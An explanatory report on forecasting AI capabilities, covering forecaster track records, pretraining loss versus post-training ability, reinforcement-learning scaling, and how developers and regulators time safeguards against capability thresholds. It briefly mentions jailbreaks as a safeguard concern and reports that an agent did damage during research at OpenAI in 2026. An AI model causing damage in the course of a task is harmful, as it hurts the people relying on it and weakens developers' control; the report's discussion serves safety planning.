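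Early in 2026, when the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December, a METR researcher published forecasts for the year. About a month later, the same researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts already felt much too conservative. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its measurements in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it was running short of the long tasks needed to check the forecasts.

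Ho and colleagues found that their ability scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single tests. Their straight line converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks, which is wide even though it comes from a single trend.

### Forecasts from 2022

People can consider factors that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method or a change in what companies are trying to improve. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI and other risks. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

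| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Level reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Level reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Level reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected much slower progress. Superforecasters did worse than experts on these AI questions, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions. On the full set, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to show that it beat the rule. Many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving subjects such as energy, which favours simple rules, so this doesn't prove that extending trends is more accurate than human forecasts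 on AI.

### Forecasts for 2025

A later survey did much better. It ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

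| Test | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

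On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by about 10 points on average. Assuming no change from the starting scores would have given an error of about 30 points. A 10-point error is good for a one-year forecast, but the best forecasts from small training runs are much more accurate.

The respondents forecast test scores accurately, but they did worse on revenue and risk. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in yearly revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many of them had doubted that a model could give non-experts much help with such weapons.

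Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. The forecasters graded their own predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but the best score by then was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion.

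### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the article, so the jump was real but looks larger in percentages than in problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the earlier leading models had solved one each and three different problems between them.

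The panel's next miss came even faster. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it predicted METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. When the survey opened, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos.

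The median expert also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Even at METR's slowest doubling time of 196 days, that would take around nine months, until early 2027. Unless the forecasters had a good reason to expect a sharp slowdown, they would have done better to start from the trend.

Researchers' forecasts were much further off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, cited in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to,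 by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median date, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have mostly made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three well-known predictions for 2025 as missed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. The ledger has settled only five forecasts and picks the most publicized ones, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about leaders in general. Grading forecasts as right or wrong also treats one that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does.

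Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the institute's panel, thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. That rule may be fair for claims about technical abilities, but Musk's prediction shows why it can't apply to everything leaders say. Todd also claims that almost everyone underestimated progress, which is truer of superforecasters, academic researchers and the public than of people who already expected rapid change. Respondents to the 2025 survey were close on several tests and too optimistic on one, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred.

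### Avoidable errors

Todd's account of his misses suggests that forecasters can improve by avoiding two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so his forecasts were too low. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much added ability as going from 10% to 20%, so scores that have just doubled from a low level may be about to rise quickly. For example, he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but models reached 40% a year earlier and 94% by September 2026.

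Many forecasters are also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers to give 90% confidence ranges for their answers to questions about AI. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, although readers could have given a range of 0 to 100 to be sure of including the answer.

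## Does scale still predict ability when later training adds so much?

Scale still predicts a base model's loss, but much of a released model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining and from how long the model works on each answer. In this reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, usually ones whose answers a program can check, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published the losses of their base models, which let outsiders compare those losses with the released models' abilities.

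### OpenAI's loss curve

The 13 losses Pachocki published all come from one fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model OpenAI had not released. On the usual definition, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of 37%, which rises to 47% at a loss of 0.761.

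Most of this improvement came in 2026. GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, according to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten.

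There are at least two explanations for the change, and they lead to different forecasts. One is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research, in which case the fast trend could continue. Some of the researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra said that key insights came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). The other is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, as forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company can catch up like this only once, so if gw is right, the rate since February is a poor basis for extrapolation.

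Part of the pattern could also be a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.90. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of about 0.95. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the early part of the curve may look flatter than it should. That would exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall.

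The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. The test text is also all code, so putting more code into the training data would lower this loss even if the model got no better at anything else. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from such choices of training data. Lourie and colleagues changed the apparent order of two sets of models just by measuring loss on different text.

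Anthropic's losses are a partial check, because they come from a different company and different code. They fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November 2026 an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a rate of about 0.04 a year since April. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR also sees a speed-up in Anthropic's data, though a less clear one, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This makes it less likely that the whole acceleration is an artefact. It also suggests that the factor of seven is due in large part to how little OpenAI's loss fell before 2026.

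### Abilities expected at a loss of 0.7

According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models became transformative in mathematics and cybersecurity once their loss fell below 0.8. OpenAI had been trying its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year before they began solving one after another, at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but nobody knows what they will be, and today's tests may not cover them.

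OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 by early 2027 on METR's faster trend, or by spring 2028 on the slower one. Even if the date were certain, this would not be a testable forecast of an ability, because it specifies a loss but no task the model should be able to do. The earlier thresholds were also identified afterwards. The models that solved open problems had extensive reinforcement learning as well as better pretraining, so their success doesn't show that a loss of 0.76 was enough by itself.

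### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. The table gives some figures from his charts. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

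| Model | Loss of the base model | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measured loss on its own code, so the Claude and GPT losses can't be compared. The ability scores aren't strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

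GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher in ability, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is even harder to forecast from loss, because its ability score is 12 points lower than o3's although its loss is clearly lower.

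These comparisons show that loss can't rank models with different post-training. They say less about models with similar post-training. Kaplan's charts also give both numbers for seven Claude models from June to November 2026:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
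| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic was improving its reinforcement learning during the same months, so later models would probably have scored higher anyway. The score also rose at different rates as loss fell. For each 0.01 fall in loss, it rose by about ten points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, but by between six and seven from Fable 5 to the November model.

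The same instability shows up in OpenAI's results. Its models' loss began falling several times faster in 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note of December 5, 2026, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. Both abilities raise scores on benchmarks that don't limit how much a model writes. In their view, OpenAI's progress came mostly from better use of many tokens for a while, then more from better single-token prediction, so overall capability could rise steadily even though the loss fell unevenly.

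METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. But it fits well with another OpenAI result. In November 2026 the company reported that as pretraining loss falls, models get steadily better at complex reasoning without a written chain of thought. Forecasts based on loss might therefore be more accurate for tasks that a model must answer immediately than for tasks where it can reason at length.

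### How much compute went in

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the number of training operations, a measure of compute. Without such a chart, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 2026 improvement came from scale and how much from better methods. A flat stretch in the loss is also hard to interpret, because a new model that only matches an older one's loss may be much smaller and cheaper to run, which would make it a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

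Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports the 10²⁶ limit. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so these much stronger Claude models used at most 2.6 times as much compute.

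This is a problem for outsiders who forecast from compute. They usually have to estimate the compute of a closed model, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that people have tended to overestimate it for Claude. On Ruan and colleagues' steep curve for unscrambling words, a tenfold error in compute is the difference between a score of 11% and one of 47%. Kaplan adds that algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute is now a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than its pretraining loss. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run.

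### Effective compute

To account for better methods, forecasters use effective compute, the amount of compute an older method would have needed for the same result. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how a company could calculate it, with made-up numbers. Suppose that the company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026:

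1. It measures the performance of the 2026 model.
2. It extends the scaling curve of its 2025 methods to find how much compute they would have needed to match that performance. Suppose the answer is 10²⁶ operations.
3. It divides this by the compute it actually used. The new methods are 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3 times as efficient.

Effective compute has therefore grown tenfold, because computation grew about threefold and better methods multiplied its effect by 3.3. A forecaster who counted only computation would have expected a much smaller improvement.

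The answer depends on the scale at which the methods are compared, because some methods help large models more than small ones. Davidson's example is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. In the company example, a model trained with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations might match one trained with the old methods and 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a 2.5-fold gain instead of a 3.3-fold one. A developer who chooses between two designs from small training runs could easily reject the one that would be better at full size.

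Outside researchers have to estimate these gains from published models. The 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let the efficiency with which models use parameters and data improve over time. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Ho and colleagues, who combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, estimated in December 2025 that the gain was about six times a year. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside companies.

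| Estimated gain per year | After one year, 10²⁵ operations are worth | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 times | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |

After three years the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 40. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Loss covers only pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect reasoning training and any test questions in the training data. A forecaster who adds a separate allowance for reinforcement learning to an efficiency gain estimated from benchmarks would therefore count some of the same progress twice.

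### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a scaling law of its own, but a much less thoroughly tested one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how a model's success rate rises during this training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

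$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The curve differs from a pretraining law in having a ceiling that depends on the training recipe. Suppose two recipes both start from a success rate of 20%, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and is halfway there after 3,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and is halfway after 10,000:

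| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 35% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 40% |
| 30,000 | 47% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 56% |

A developer who stopped the comparison at 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the worse recipe for a long run. Khatri and colleagues found that recipes differ in the best performance they can reach, although many common design choices mainly affect how fast a model gets there.

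They tested the formula by running their best recipe on a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well. This test extrapolated over a factor of two in compute, within one run, and used held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. The pretraining forecasts for OLMo 2 and Llama 3 extrapolated much further and predicted the performance of models that were not part of the fit. The result can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast the outcome of a run that hasn't started.

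A later example shows how much a second developer can add to a finished model. The software company Cognition took Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for programming, and trained it further. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports these scores:

| Programming test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2, after more training | Fable 5.1 |
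|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% |

The extra training added between 4.5 and 5.8 points on each test. To forecast Kimi K3's final ability from its pretraining, someone would have had to anticipate what another company would do with the model months later. The last row is a reason not to treat "programming" as one ability. SWE-2 scores within a point of Fable 5.1 or higher on the first three tests, but less than half as high on the fourth.

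The arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning may also explain why progress sped up at different times at different companies. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speed-up, when their scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast. OpenAI's came in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic adopted this training later, although others attribute its speed-up to AI agents that help with research.

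A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that the effect would be temporary. Compute for reinforcement learning was quickly catching up with compute for pretraining, and after that both could grow only as fast as total compute. In the commenter's view, the catch-up would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year in total. OpenAI's faster trend has lasted longer than we would expect if the commenter were right, but a company can't keep increasing one part of its budget faster than the whole, so the argument may still hold for later years.

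### Compute spent on each answer

Even a finished model has no single level of ability, because its score depends on how much it writes before it answers. A model with N parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing T tokens takes about 2NT operations. With 70 billion parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that such reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so the loss curve leaves out this source of ability too.

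Developers now sell the same model at several levels of effort. Cognition trained all of SWE-2's levels in a single run. A forecast such as "60% on this test" is incomplete unless it states how many tokens the model may use. Two testers can measure the same model correctly and get different scores because they set different token limits.

Another way to spend compute is to let the model try several times. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

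$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If p = 10%, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 96% in 30. But a benchmark score of 10% is an average across problems, and the model's chance of success can vary between them. If it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, its score stays at 10% however often it tries. A developer therefore needs the success rate on each problem to forecast the benefit of repeated attempts. A user also needs some way to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for an essay.

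Falling token prices can hide the cost of longer answers. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for model quality, token prices fell by about half per year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens. A company that budgets for a future model using only the trend in token prices will probably set aside too little.

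### Forecasting a finished model

The three stages leave a developer with different things to predict:

| Stage | What a developer can forecast | What the forecast needs | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Loss, and scores on tasks where small models already beat guessing | A ladder of small models | A new data mix or a method that works differently at scale |
| Reinforcement learning | The rest of a run, on problems like those used in training | The early part of the same run | A change of recipe or a different kind of task |
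| Answering | The benefit of more attempts | The finished model's success rate on each problem | Attempts that fail for the same reason |

Only the first row is a forecast from scale in the original sense. The forecasts in the second and third rows require a model that already exists, although the developer can still make them before release.

A forecast for the whole process would also need to account for how much a better base model helps the later stages. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider this unclear in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, forecasters might not be able to infer much about future abilities even from a halt in pretraining loss improvements. Khatri and colleagues did find that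 the larger of two models had a higher ceiling, but two models are far too few to fit a curve.

The obvious experiment is to train models of increasing size with the same reinforcement learning, then use the scores at which they level off to predict the final score of a larger model. This would work best on tasks that the small models sometimes solve. If they never solve a task, they would never earn a reward, so their scores would not improve even if a larger model could learn the task quickly.

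## How do developers and regulators use forecasts to prepare safeguards?

Some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, take months to build. Developers can't test a model for a dangerous ability until the model exists, and if they wait for the result before starting on a safeguard, the model will have the ability for months before the safeguard is ready. They therefore have to start work based on a forecast. Many developers have set capability thresholds for this reason, which are levels of ability at which they plan to have stronger safeguards in place.

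### Counting back from a threshold

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how long one piece of safeguard preparation took. In February 2026, the company decided to build its own method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to find at least as much as all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined. Anthropic allowed a little over ten months and finished in seven and a half. It had warned that progress on such research problems is hard to predict.

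Suppose that in January 2027 a developer expects one of its models to reach a threshold in January 2028, and that the safeguard takes eight months to build. Work could start in May 2027 if the forecast were exact, but it isn't, so the developer has to count back from the earliest likely date. Each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true date, with a 5% chance that the model reaches the threshold before the range begins.

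| Forecast range | Latest start if the safeguard takes 8 months | Latest start if it takes 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 to February 2028 | April 2027 | February 2027 |
| October 2027 to April 2028 | February 2027 | December 2026 |
| July 2027 to July 2028 | November 2026 | September 2026 |

All three forecasts have the same middle date, but under the widest one the developer is already at least two months late. It can delay the model, restrict who uses it, or accept a higher risk of having no safeguard in time. Starting early also has a drawback, because a safeguard begun in November 2026 would be ready in July 2027 and probably go unused for half a year.

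An error in a forecast score also shifts the date when models are expected to reach that score. If scores on a relevant test rise by two points a month, the OLMo ladder's four-point error shifts the date by two months, and the ten-point error of the survey about 2025 shifts it by five. When scores rise more slowly, the same errors shift the date further.

Most thresholds also describe what people could do with a model rather than how it scores on a test. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. A scaling law fitted to exam questions can't predict that ability directly, so someone has to judge which score would indicate significant help. That judgement may be less certain than the forecast of the score.

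### What the companies' policies require

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The early versions tied testing to scale. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a new full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured those improvements in months because it had no better way to gauge their effect.

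The original policy also had a sixfold buffer, which Anthropic dropped in October 2024. The company explained that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large the gap between current models and a threshold should be.

A margin measured in compute also gives less time when progress speeds up. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If the pace doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year:

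| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

At the faster rate, a sixfold buffer would run out before Anthropic could have finished its jailbreak-finding method.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and replaced the fourfold rule with regular risk reports. The table compares the version in force since July 2026 with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules. The OpenAI row uses the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties. The Google DeepMind row uses the Frontier Safety Framework as published in 2025.

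| Company | What it forecasts | What triggers a new assessment | Margin below a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether AI will double the pace of AI progress | Three to six months since the last risk report, or a significantly more capable model | No fixed figure |
| OpenAI | No dates in the public framework | An updated model, or reason to think that a model's risks have changed | No fixed figure, but it has counted a threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule that out |
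| Google DeepMind | Whether a model could reach a threshold before the next tests | Regular tests, more often if progress speeds up | An alert level below the threshold |

Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. OpenAI's six-monthly check is weaker, since the company only decides whether the report on a model needs updating. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

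Google DeepMind's alert level is the closest to the calculation above, because the company has to consider how far a model's abilities could rise before the next test. In its first framework, from 2024, the company aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

OpenAI's approach doesn't require a forecast of when an ability will appear. OpenAI treats a single round of test results as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may bring out more ability later. If it can't rule out a dangerous ability, it can apply the stronger safeguards anyway. Anthropic had a similar rule in 2025. These rules protect against tests that underestimate a finished model, but they don't give developers the months needed to build a safeguard that doesn't exist yet.

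Regular testing works best when abilities grow gradually. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as one limitation of its safety argument. If a model crosses a threshold between two rounds of tests, developers could miss it for weeks or months, whatever the safety margin.

### Acting before the ability appears

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, based on what it expected rather than what it had observed. One way to meet this threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling.

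In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces the announcement through Anthropic's documents. In an earlier version of its share prospectus, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

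METR provided some outside evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. But well-specified tasks are only part of the overall capability the threshold covers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

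Acting on an expectation is sensible when preparation takes months, but outsiders can't check this one. Anthropic gave no date by which the doubling should be visible and no range for its size, so even a year of slower progress might not prove the expectation wrong. The practical effect is also unclear. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic doesn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have crossed it.

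Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, and was strengthening its models for defensive cybersecurity work. Making this assumption is simpler than forecasting which model will reach that level, but if it is wrong, some models get safeguards they didn't need.

The level of risk also determines how early OpenAI must have safeguards ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Only a forecast made before training therefore leaves time to prepare for a critical ability. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI had to overhaul its controls when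 its models reached the critical level for cyber ability in August 2026, and monitoring added about 20% to the compute used in development.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI described reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. The reviews reduce how much the company has to forecast at once, because researchers can measure a model's abilities before staff use it and learn from the staff's experience before the public uses it. The company still needs a forecast at the start, because an agent can do damage during research, as had already happened to OpenAI in 2026.

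### Forecasts in law

The EU goes furthest in asking companies to forecast abilities. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must divide each risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or other companies' forecasts. Signatories must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties, choose the points that will trigger lighter tests, and allow a safety margin.

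The table of starting dates requires this information. But OpenAI's public framework, which serves as its summary for the EU code, gives tiers, trigger points and safety margins without dates. The dates may be in the full version, which goes to the EU's AI Office. If they are only there, outsiders can't compare them with what happens. A regulator would need several years of such dates to learn whose forecasts to trust.

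The AI Act itself requires a much easier forecast. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations. Developers plan the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so they can calculate the number of operations almost exactly before training starts.

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Neither law requires developers to estimate when their models will reach a capability threshold, so a company can comply by describing how it tests its existing models.

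SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, even counting reinforcement learning, and considers this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still be above the threshold. A developer with even one model above it has to publish a framework, so the law can cover a company without covering all of its models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of the Claude models.

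### A common limit on loss

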